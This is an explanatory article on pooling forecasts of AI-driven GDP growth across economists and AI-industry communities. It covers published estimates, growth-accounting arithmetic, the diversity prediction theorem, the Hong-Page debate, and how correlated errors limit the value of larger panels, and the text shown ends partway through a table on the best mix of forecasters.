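# Pooling forecasts of AI-driven economic growth across professional communities

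## What is being forecast, and how far apart are the forecasts?

Since 2023, economists, banks and AI companies have published estimates of how much AI will speed up economic growth. The estimates range from under a tenth of a percentage point a year to about 30 points, which is some two and a half times the peak growth rates of East Asia's boom economies in the twentieth century. Academic economists' estimates are mostly near the bottom of this range, and those from people in the AI industry are mostly higher. Each of these groups is a community, meaning that its members share training, a workplace, reading or colleagues. One proposal for getting a better estimate is to pool forecasts from people deliberately chosen from different communities, combining the forecasts into one by averaging or some other rule.

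The forecasts are of economy-wide growth caused by AI, not of AI companies' revenue, which can multiply while the wider economy barely grows.

### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage change after inflation. Excess growth is the number of percentage points that AI adds to yearly growth. If the economy would have grown by 2% without AI but grows by 3.5% with it, excess growth is 1.5 points. Statistical offices can't measure excess growth directly, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI.

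Many forecasts concern a narrower quantity, total factor productivity (TFP): the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Growth accounting ties it to GDP, with s for the share of income that goes to labour:

GDP growth = TFP growth + (1 − s) × capital growth + s × labour growth

When productivity rises, investment tends to follow, and in the long run capital grows about as fast as GDP. Putting that into the equation gives GDP growth = TFP growth / s + labour growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set s at 0.6, TFP growth without AI at 1% and labour growth at 0.33%, which gives the familiar 2% a year. An extra percentage point of TFP growth then eventually adds about 1.7 points to GDP growth, so TFP forecasts look smaller than GDP forecasts even when the forecasters agree.

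Small differences in yearly growth compound into large differences in the size of the economy. The table starts from a US economy of $30 trillion, roughly its present size, and assumes 2% growth without AI.

| Excess growth | Total growth per year | GDP after ten years | Compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2% | $36.6 trillion | |
| 0.1 points | 2.1% | $36.9 trillion | 1% larger |
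| 1 point | 3% | $40.3 trillion | 10% larger |
| 10 points | 12% | $93 trillion | 2.5 times as large |
| 30 points | 32% | $480 trillion | 13 times as large |

A tenth of a percentage point of annual growth would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to GDP statistics, while 30 points would double the economy every two and a half years.

### Cunningham's list

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, gathered the published figures in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Most economists' estimates fall between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points of excess growth, while most estimates from AI insiders fall between 3 and 30.

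| Forecaster | Points per year | What grows, and where | Kind of number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT economist (2024) | 0.07 | TFP, US | Model output that Acemoglu defends |
| OECD, the club of mostly rich countries (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP, US | Range of model outputs |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Output per worker, US | Projection, with an open starting date |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic (2025) | 3 to 5 | GDP, US | Stated belief |
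| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, economists (2024) | 18 | GDP, advanced economies | Output of one scenario |
| GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI (2025) | 30 | World output | Model output |

Acemoglu gets his figure by multiplying a few estimates. AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is only part of total cost, so the gain in TFP is at most 0.71% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different inputs in the same formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the gap to those inputs.

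Goldman Sachs's 1.5-point forecast covers the ten years after businesses widely adopt AI, whenever that happens, so a slow start would not refute it. Clark's range is a personal opinion and appears to refer to total growth, which would make the excess about 1 to 3 points.

The two largest figures are the easiest to misread. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a scenario in which AI learns to do every task within 20 years, and their paper also includes a business-as-usual scenario. In the GATE model, investors pay for computing power, which automates tasks, and the added output funds more computing power. With the model's default settings, growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, its lead author, does not personally predict that for the US over the next ten years, but expects growth of that kind later and allows that the model may be wrong.

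Forecasts vary within each community. The economists Korinek and Suh have a forecast among the highest on record. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AI to blend into the existing trend of about 2% a year, which puts him below most of the economists. Two other estimates by economists, 2.5 points from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, fall between the two camps.

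Comparisons of these forecasts sometimes confuse annual rates with cumulative totals. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold, but it divides Korinek's yearly 18% by Acemoglu's ten-year 0.71%. On an annual basis, the gap is about 250-fold. Korinek and colleagues group an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, with Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year, but the Penn Wharton brief on Cunningham's list gives 1.5% *in total* by 2035. Comparisons can also confuse peak growth with average growth. Cunningham (2025) reports in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that output triples in 15 years in Korinek and Suh's forecast, which is an average of 7.6% a year, well below 18%.

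The forecasts on the list are also not all independent. The BIS took its productivity assumption from Goldman Sachs and Baily's group, and the European Central Bank and International Monetary Fund studies both reuse Acemoglu's framework.

### Forecasts from 2026

Korinek is now an economist at Anthropic, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published at Anthropic in September 2026 cover nearly the whole range of forecasts in a single model. Without AI, the US economy grows by 2.0% in 2030. With AI, it grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%, depending on how much cognitive work AI can do by then, how widely firms use it and how much it saves on each task. GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than without AI. In the top scenario, growth averages only about 7% a year from 2024 to 2030 because nearly all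 the acceleration comes at the end, which again shows how much the choice of year matters.

Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios "not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. In October 2026 Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reported this as the forecast of an internal company model, but the figure matches the extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, where GDP reaches $44.4 trillion. Some of the outside economists who reviewed the model thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario already understated the data.

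Charles Jones co-wrote both the Anthropic paper and a paper with Christopher Tonetti. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) draws one of the year's lowest figures from the paper with Tonetti: output about 4% higher by 2040, or around 0.3 points of extra growth a year. The corresponding figure from the Anthropic paper is 13 points. Neither figure is necessarily what Jones expects.

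Plain statements of belief are scarcer. According to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026), Musk wrote in September that AI could double US growth to 4% in 2027, while the Federal Reserve's median projection was 2.4%. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast expected economists to call the staff insane for going on record about 10% annual growth.

The best evidence on what people believe comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey in which academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public answered the same questions. The median respondent in every group expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government and private baselines are 1.7% to 2.0%, so even if AI accounts for the whole difference, it adds only 0.5 to 0.8 points, far less than the 3 to 30 points on Cunningham's list. Clark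 (2026), in *Import AI 452*, found the result surprising because many experts at AI labs describe an economy that changes much faster. He wondered whether it counts against rapid AI progress or only shows that people are bad at thinking about exponential growth.

The way the question is asked also seems to matter. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, but did not ask them for a growth rate. They then ran the median answers through their model. According to Anthropic, the result was GDP 10% above the path without AI in 2030, slightly more than the 8.3% in the scenario with 5.4% growth. The samples and dates differ, but people seem to expect very capable AI without reflecting that expectation in their GDP forecasts.

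### Where the two priors come from

A prior is what a person believes about a quantity before seeing a given piece of evidence, including how sure they are and how likely they think extreme values are. Economists and AI researchers formed their priors from different material.

Economists learn a history in which growth is steady. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) recounts that real US output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and that electrification, the combustion engine, computers and the internet did not change that trend. Adoption was slow each time, taking 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerisation, according to AI Frontiers. The early data on AI fit this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds a boom in data-centre investment but only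 a small effect on productivity growth so far, and attributes the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

A theory of bottlenecks supports the historical argument. If production needs many kinds of task and one kind cannot replace another, then automating an industry that makes up a share x of the economy can multiply GDP by at most 1/(1 − x). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so automating all of it would add about 2%, once. Cognitive work is at least 30%, and automating all of it would add about 42%, or about 3.5 points a year if it takes a decade. A forecast of 0.1 points therefore implies that AI will take over only a small part of cognitive work in the next ten years, while a forecast of 30 points implies that it will get well beyond cognitive work, into physical tasks or the discovery of new ideas.

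People in AI follow quantities that change much faster than economic output. The computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a human would need for them. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months. The price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold or more each year. To people who follow these trends, 2% growth looks like a feature of economies whose workers could not be copied.

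Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* summarises a talk in which Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of GATE, put numbers on this. A modern data-centre chip performs about as many operations per second as a human brain and costs around $50,000. If software ran on it as efficiently as thought runs on a brain, the chip would produce as much value in a year as a worker does. That is enough to buy another chip, so productive capacity could double every year. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that software can match the brain's efficiency.

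An economist can reply, using an argument from the 2025 essay, that computing power grew by about 40% a year for decades under Moore's law while GDP grew by only 2% or 3%, because people remained the bottleneck. An AI researcher will answer that AI, unlike earlier computers, may not need those people. Cunningham objects that most academic forecasts assume AI's abilities will stay at their present level. Slow growth in 2026 does little to settle the disagreement, because the forecasters who predict the fastest growth expect the acceleration later.

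### Two priors meet the same evidence

Suppose a study arrives with an estimate of excess growth: 4 points, with a variance of 1. Variance measures spread, and its square root gives the size of a typical miss, here 1 point. An economist started out expecting 2 points with a variance of 1. An engineer started out expecting 8 with a variance of 4, and so was higher but less sure. When beliefs follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the rule for learning is

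new estimate = old estimate + w × (reading − old estimate)

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the variance of the reading. For the economist, w is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, and the new estimate is 3. For the engineer, w is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the estimate drops from 8 to 4.8.

Both have reasoned correctly from the same study, and they still disagree by 1.8 points, down from 6. The engineer moved further because the engineer was less certain. With four independent studies that each found 4, they would end at 3.6 and 4.2. Evidence does narrow the disagreement, but GDP figures that bear on AI arrive slowly. The example also assumes that the two agree on what the study measures, but an economist may take slow adoption as a sign of lasting limits and an engineer may take it as a delay.

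A mean and a variance don't show how much probability a person gives to extreme values, the tails of the distribution. The economist's normal curve has thin tails. Excess growth of 10 points lies eight standard deviations from its centre, which makes it practically impossible. Suppose a colleague gives 90% probability to the economist's belief and 10% to a scenario in which AI automates research and excess growth centres on 15 points with a variance of 25. If the study's estimate is 4, both end at about 3 and can't be told apart. If the estimate is 10, the economist moves halfway towards it, to 6, while the colleague ends at about 10.2, because an estimate of 10 is so much likelier in the second scenario that nearly all the colleague's probability shifts there.

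Real forecasts have tails like this. Economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which they thought growth could rise a great deal. The median forecast of 2.5% does not reflect this possibility.

### The proposal to pool, and the doubts

If economists rely on the history of growth and engineers on trends in computing, each may be leaving out something the other knows, and a pool that includes both might be more accurate. The proposal is to deliberately seek out both economists and engineers, and especially embedded economists, meaning trained economists employed by AI or technology companies, since they have been exposed to both kinds of material. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for economists to build macroeconomic models of AI and publish GDP forecasts. Cunningham has also suggested getting more forecasts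 by sponsoring a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write short, very explicit ones, with prizes for the most compelling.

There are good reasons to doubt that pooling forecasts across communities would work. People may join AI companies because they already expected fast growth, in which case their forecasts reflect who applied as much as what they learned there. Forecasters in different communities may also make the same errors because they have read the same studies and borrowed each other's assumptions, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. If economists and AI employees in the survey both give a median of 2.5%, the communities may also disagree less than the famous forecasts suggest, which would leave less to gain from pooling.

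AI Frontiers advises policymakers against averaging the extremes because the forecasts rest on rival accounts of how AI affects an economy. It recommends that governments track wages, adoption and research output to learn which account is right. The arithmetic gives this advice some support, because the result depends on the kind of average used. The ordinary average of Acemoglu's 0.07 and GATE's 30 is about 15, close to Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.4, nearly the same as Goldman Sachs's projection.

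## Why can an average beat the people who are averaged?

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one forecast is half a point too low and another is half a point too high, their average is exactly right.

### The error identity

Let x be one person's forecast, m the average of all the forecasts and t the outcome. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the forecast to the average and the distance from the average to the outcome:

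x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now take the average over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The variance is zero if everyone agrees and positive otherwise, so the average forecast's squared error equals the forecasters' average squared error when they all agree and is smaller whenever they disagree.

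Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for committees of neural networks estimating the same quantity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Their version also covers weighted averages whose weights are positive and add up to one. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the diversity prediction theorem, in which crowd error equals average error minus diversity.

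Anyone can calculate the variance of the forecasts before the outcome is known. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose new training examples, picking the inputs on which their networks disagreed most, because the networks' average squared error can never be smaller than their variance. The same limit applies to growth forecasts. If we treat Acemoglu's 0.07 points and GATE's 30 as forecasts of a single quantity, their variance is about 224, so the typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) will be at least about 15 points whatever happens to the economy.

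Low variance doesn't show that predictions are accurate. Networks that share a strong bias agree closely and are all wrong, and the same can happen to people. The matching medians in the 2026 survey therefore don't show that 2.5% is right.

### Bracketing

Suppose an economist forecasts GDP growth of 3.5% for some future year and an engineer forecasts 5.3%. Their average is 4.4%. The table applies the identity to two possible outcomes.

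| | Growth is 4% | Growth is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economist's squared error (3.5%) | 0.25 | 42.25 |
| Engineer's squared error (5.3%) | 1.69 | 22.09 |
| Average of the two squared errors | 0.97 | 32.17 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Squared error of the average (4.4%) | 0.16 | 31.36 |

The variance is 0.81 in both columns because it doesn't depend on the outcome. At 4% growth, subtracting it removes five-sixths of the average squared error, and the pool beats both forecasters. At 10% growth, it removes less than 3% of the error, and the pool does much worse than the engineer.

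The two cases differ because 4% lies between the two forecasts and 10% lies above both. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) uses the term bracketing for cases where two people's estimates fall on different sides of the truth. Its effect is easiest to see with plain distances instead of squares. At 4% growth, the two forecasters miss by 0.5 and 1.3 points, or 0.9 on average, while the pool misses by only 0.4. At 10%, they miss by 6.5 and 4.7, or 5.6 on average, and the pool also misses by 5.6 because both forecasts are too low and their errors don't cancel.

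In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many participants wrongly believed, across a range of tasks, that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

Although the pool beats the average judge, it beats the *better* of two forecasters only if the outcome falls in the middle half of the gap between their forecasts, here between 3.95% and 4.85%. Outside that range, backing the better forecaster would have been more accurate than pooling, but that requires knowing who the better forecaster is. If growth is going to be 10%, choosing between the economist and the engineer by tossing a coin gives an expected squared error of 32.17, slightly worse than the pool's. Someone who can pick the closer forecaster 55% of the time does better than the pool. So when the outcome lies far outside the forecasts, even a little skill at telling good forecasters from bad ones helps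 more than averaging.

When forecasts disagree very widely, they almost certainly bracket the outcome, but that doesn't make their average useful. Suppose AI raises annual growth by 1 percentage point. Acemoglu's figure and GATE's bracket that outcome, and the squared error of their average is less than half the average of their squared errors. But the average is 14 points too high, while Acemoglu's figure is less than 1 point too low.

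The result also depends on how we score errors. The identity needs squared error. The weaker claim, that the average does better than a forecast picked at random, holds for any strictly convex measure, as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains. A measure is strictly convex if each further point of error adds more to the penalty than the one before. With other scoring rules, the average can do worse than a random member of the group, as LessWrong's *error of crowds* describes. For example, a rule might count a forecast as a success only if it is within half a point of actual growth. If growth is then 3.5%, the economist succeeds and the 4.4% average fails. A government that has to prepare for either ordinary or explosive growth may also have little use for a number halfway between them.

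### Adding a different forecaster

The identity subtracts the forecasts' diversity, measured by their variance, from their average error. Adding a forecaster changes both terms, so a more diverse pool is not necessarily more accurate. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any set of numbers, whether or not they come from experts, and it compares a pool only with its own members.

Suppose the economist and the engineer add a third person's forecast of 12%. The average rises from 4.4% to 6.9% and the variance from 0.81 to 13.4. If growth turns out to be 4%, the average squared error of the individual forecasts rises by more than the variance, from 0.97 to 22.0, so the pool's squared error rises from 0.16 to 8.6. If growth turns out to be 10%, the pool's squared error falls from 31.4 to 9.4. The third forecast increases the variance by the same amount in both cases, but it reduces the pool's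 error only if growth ends up above about 5.7%, the midpoint between the old average and the new one.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) says it is a basic mathematical error to use the identity to argue for diversity, and points out that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the identity. If every forecaster is exactly right, the average is right too, without any diversity. But the average can be far off no matter how much the forecasters disagree.

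Inviting embedded economists or engineers to forecast AI growth is therefore justified only if there is reason to think they know something the present pool doesn't or err in a different direction, not merely because they are different.

### Hong and Page's claim about diverse groups

Some of the enthusiasm for diverse groups comes from a separate result about solving problems together. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 high scorers and 20 picked at random. They described conditions under which the random 20 do better, because the best performers in a large population tend to think alike.

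Their main evidence is a computer simulation. Two thousand points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the problem solvers look for high values. Each solver is a procedure with three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves to one if its value is higher, and stops when none of its three steps leads to an improvement. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when nobody can improve on the current point.

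In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 when working alone, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. But over 50 trials in which the solvers worked as groups, the random solvers averaged 94.53 and the best solvers 92.56. The best solvers shared many step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
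- no solver always finds the best solution;
- for every solution short of the best, some solver in the population will move on from it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group beats a group of the best individuals from a larger draw.

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, criticized both parts. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* shows that the theorem is false as stated, because solvers can move between two solutions of equal value without improving anything. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial. Her illustration has six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least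 fifty copies of the best kind, so the best fifty solvers are identical and do no better than one of them. The theorem then amounts to the claim that everyone together beats many copies of one person, which doesn't help an employer, because real applicants are not identical.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. Each did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which suggested to Thompson that randomness explained the result.

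The replies have mostly defended the simulation. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but sees value in the point about randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They also built groups without randomness, choosing solvers that together covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups clearly beat the random ones. This is good evidence against Thompson's explanation. Hong and Page measured diversity poorly, but covering different methods does seem to be what helps.

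Grim and colleagues found a more serious limit. When every point has an independent random value, a solver's success on one landscape doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. They then made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Success carried over from one problem to another, as it should for a real expert, and the best solvers won beyond a modest degree of smoothness. Their advantage was small, at 0.760 against 0.756 in one setting, and it disappeared when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

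*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* goes further and changes the theorem's assumptions to derive the opposite result, that ability trumps diversity. The fairest reading of the dispute seems to be that of Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They conclude from their own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

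### What carries over to forecasts

Little of this applies directly to numerical forecasts. In the simulation, everyone can see which of two points has the higher value, so the group always keeps the better one and a useless member only wastes some time. When people average forecasts of growth in 2035, nobody can yet check which forecast is best, and every bad forecast pulls the average towards itself, as the 12% forecast did above when growth was 4%.

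Some of the reasoning carries over, because a person's contribution still depends on who else is in the group. A tenth forecaster who uses the same data and methods as the other nine adds little. The error identity implies that replacing an accurate forecaster with a less accurate but more unusual one lowers the pool's error only if the variance of the forecasts rises by more than their average squared error.

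If skill at forecasting ordinary GDP doesn't carry over to an economy with very capable AI, choosing the forecasters with the best records would help less than it seems to, and a broad pool would look better by comparison.

### Simple averages in economic forecasting

The identity guarantees only that an average beats its typical member. Economists have spent more than fifty years testing whether it also beats more sophisticated methods. The modern literature began with a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, which showed how to weight forecasts by the size and correlation of their past errors. Such weights should in theory do at least as well as equal ones, but people have to estimate them from limited records, and the estimated weights often do no better than a simple average.

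Clemen (1989) reviewed the first two decades of this work in *Combining forecasts*, whose bibliography lists 209 papers according to Armstrong's later review, also called *Combining Forecasts*. Clemen concluded that combining can improve accuracy substantially and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. But Armstrong, in a comment alongside Clemen's review (1989), described the gains as "consistent but modest".

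Several of the tests concern the growth or size of whole economies:

- Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of US gross national product from four large econometric models. The simple average was one of the three methods that did best. Another of the three assumed that the models' errors were independent.
- Stock and Watson (2004) tried several methods on output growth in seven countries and found that the simplest were the most stable and accurate.
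- Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They tested five families of alternatives, including weights based on past performance and averages that drop extreme forecasts. For GDP growth and unemployment, few of them beat the simple average.

For inflation, Genre and colleagues found stronger evidence that other methods improve on the simple average, but they still saw no reason to stop using equal weights for the survey's headline figure. Hubrich and Skudelny (2016) found that weighting by past performance beat simple averaging in a European Central Bank working paper on euro area inflation. Records of past accuracy can evidently help for some quantities, but the evidence is weaker for GDP growth, the quantity that matters here.

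Nobody fully understands why simple averages do so well, according to Timmermann in *Forecast Combinations*. One practical advantage is that nobody has to identify the best forecaster beforehand. *To combine or not to combine* (2005) compared forecasts on 3,003 data series and found that the best individual forecasts were on average as accurate as the best combinations. But "best" here meant whichever forecast had turned out most accurate, which a person choosing in advance can't know. Makridakis and Winkler (1983) found in *Averages of Forecasts* that averaging more methods improved accuracy and made the choice of methods matter less.

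These results make a simple average a sensible starting point for AI growth, but they come from easier conditions. Professional forecasters in the European survey predict the same few quantities repeatedly, so researchers can compare methods over many outcomes. Forecasts of AI growth in the 2030s have no such record yet. Ordinary growth also stays within a few points of its usual rate in most years, so it has a fair chance of landing among the forecasts, where averaging helps most. If AI pushes growth to 10% and every panel member expects 2% to 4%, any weighted average of their forecasts will miss by at least 6 points. Most of these studies also compare ways to combine an existing set of forecasts, so they give far better guidance on weighting a panel than on choosing its members.

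## How much can forecasts from a few backgrounds tell us?

Averaging can't remove shared error, and people who learned from the same teachers and read the same statistics probably have a good deal of it. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if they don't tend to miss in the same direction and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together.

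### Why experts agree

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models how experts come to give similar answers. Each expert takes the same pieces of information, or cues, and adds them up using their own weights, with some random noise. Experts agree more if they use similar weights, if there is less noise and if the cues are correlated. Over most of the range examined, the correlation between cues matters most, because when cues point the same way, experts who weight them differently still reach similar answers.

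They tested the model on four groups of self-described baseball experts, 16 people in all, who estimated the value of players from four or five statistics. In one group, the statistics had an average correlation of 0.74 and the estimates had a correlation of 0.88. In another, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.61. The model's predictions put all four groups in the right order and were off by at most 0.08, though the groups were tiny.

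Experts with the same training tend to learn the same methods, and they read each other's reports and discuss their views. In the model, this makes the weights they give to cues more alike. But when Broomell and Budescu simulated thousands of experts who applied different weighting rules to the same eight cues, the differences in weights had little effect on how much the experts agreed. So if economists from rival schools of thought all start from the same productivity statistics, they may add less variety to the pool than their arguments suggest.

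The model assumes that everyone sees every cue, but people in different communities often don't. If one noise-free expert relied only on productivity statistics and another only on trends in computing power, their forecasts would be exactly as correlated as those two sets of figures. This is a reason to include forecasters from outside economics, not just economists with other theories.

People who are right agree with each other, so agreement is not in itself a fault. Broomell and Budescu calculated the minimum correlation between experts implied by the accuracy of their cues. In the cases they examined, the actual correlation was at least halfway from that minimum to perfect agreement, so much of it came from shared inputs and methods.

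### How many independent forecasters a panel is worth

Suppose n forecasters have errors of equal variance v, and any two of their errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent forecasters it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent forecasters that the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

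Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low".

| Correlation of errors | 5 people are worth | 40 people are worth | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.95 | 2 |
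| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* included 69 economists. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much information as 69/35, or about two, independent forecasters, and adding a thousand more economists like them would not raise that number above two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation of errors in forecasts of AI-driven growth until there are outcomes to compare them with.

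The correlation is higher than that for ordinary growth. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. They estimated that forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for growth, depending on how many quarters ahead they were forecasting, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For next quarter's growth, averaging five forecasters reduced the expected squared error by 16% compared with relying on one, and averaging fifteen reduced it by about 18%. The improvement from adding an eleventh forecaster was less than 2% of the improvement from adding a second.

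Some of that correlation comes from bad luck rather than bad reasoning. An unforeseen recession makes nearly every growth forecast too high, and a similar surprise could affect forecasts of AI-driven growth.

Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula holds on average across all possible panels of a given size, even when some pairs of forecasters are more correlated than others, as in the real survey. In that case, r is the average covariance (the overlap between two people's errors, before scaling) divided by the average variance. Individual panels can do much better or worse than this average, so who is on the panel still matters long after adding more similar people has stopped helping.

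High correlations also make weights based on past errors unreliable. Clemen and Winkler (1986) found this in *Combining Economic Forecasts* with four econometric models. The models' errors had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, so the four were worth about 1.1 independent models. When errors are this similar, the calculated weights depend on tiny differences between the models. In one case, the forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%. The method gave one model a weight of 3.4 and another −2.4, and the combined forecast was −9.0%.

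### Errors shared by everyone, by a community and by nobody

One way to account for correlated errors, which Diebold and colleagues also use, is to split each error into a common part and a personal part. Communities call for a part in between:

error = part shared by everyone + part shared within the community + personal part

Let S, C and I be the variances of these three parts, and suppose that the parts are independent of each other and average out to zero over many forecasts. A panel drawn from G communities, with n people from each, then has an average error with variance

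S + C/G + I/(Gn)

The shared error is the same in every forecast, so averaging does not change it. The average includes G separate community errors and Gn personal errors.

If S = 1, C = 1 and I = 2, the errors of two people from the same community have a correlation of 0.5, and the errors of two people from different communities have a correlation of 0.25.

| Panel | Variance of the average error |
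| --- | --- |
| One person | 4.00 |
| Fifty people from one community | 2.04 |
| Three people, each from a different community | 2.00 |
| Two communities of 25 | 1.54 |
| Five communities of ten | 1.24 |
| Fifty people, each from a different community | 1.06 |

With these numbers, three people from three communities do slightly better than fifty from one. Doubling the single-community panel to a hundred people would lower its error only from 2.04 to 2.02. No panel's error falls below 1, because adding people or communities doesn't reduce S.

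The benefit of recruiting more widely depends on how large S is compared with C. In the table, where S is 1, spreading fifty people over five communities instead of one reduces the variance by 39%. If S were 4, the same change would reduce the variance by only 16%, from 5.04 to 4.24.

Differences among members of a community give some idea of I, and differences between community averages give some idea of C. But we can't estimate S until the outcome is known, because an error that raises every forecast by, say, 3 points leaves the differences between them unchanged. A panel can therefore be diverse by every available measure and still have most of its error in S, which diversity doesn't reduce.

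Real panels are also lopsided. Besides the 69 economists, the 2026 survey included 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Suppose that each group is one community and that S, C and I are as in the table. If we average all 560 answers, the public gets more than 70% of the weight, and the variance is 1.54, the same as for two equal communities. If we average each group first and then average the four results, the variance is 1.26. (The formula also puts each person in exactly one community, which doesn't suit an economist at an AI company, whose errors may overlap with those of both economists and engineers.)

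### Accurate forecasters or varied ones?

So far we have assumed that every community is equally good at forecasting. Lamberson and Page drop that assumption in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*. They divide forecasters into types. Members of a type are equally accurate on average, and their errors overlap more with each other than with those of other types. To forecast best, a small group should draw most of its members from the most accurate type, while a large group should draw most from the type whose members' errors overlap least with each other.

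The three-part formula shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that S = 1 for both economists and engineers. Economists have C = 2 and I = 1, and engineers have C = 1 and I = 6. A single economist is then more accurate, with an error variance of 4 compared with 8 for a single engineer, but engineers have less error in common.

| Size of panel | All economists | All engineers | Best mix | Variance of the best mix |
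| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 2 economists, 1 engineer | 2.89 |
| 30 | 3.03 | 2.20 | 11 economists, 19 engineers | 1.81 |

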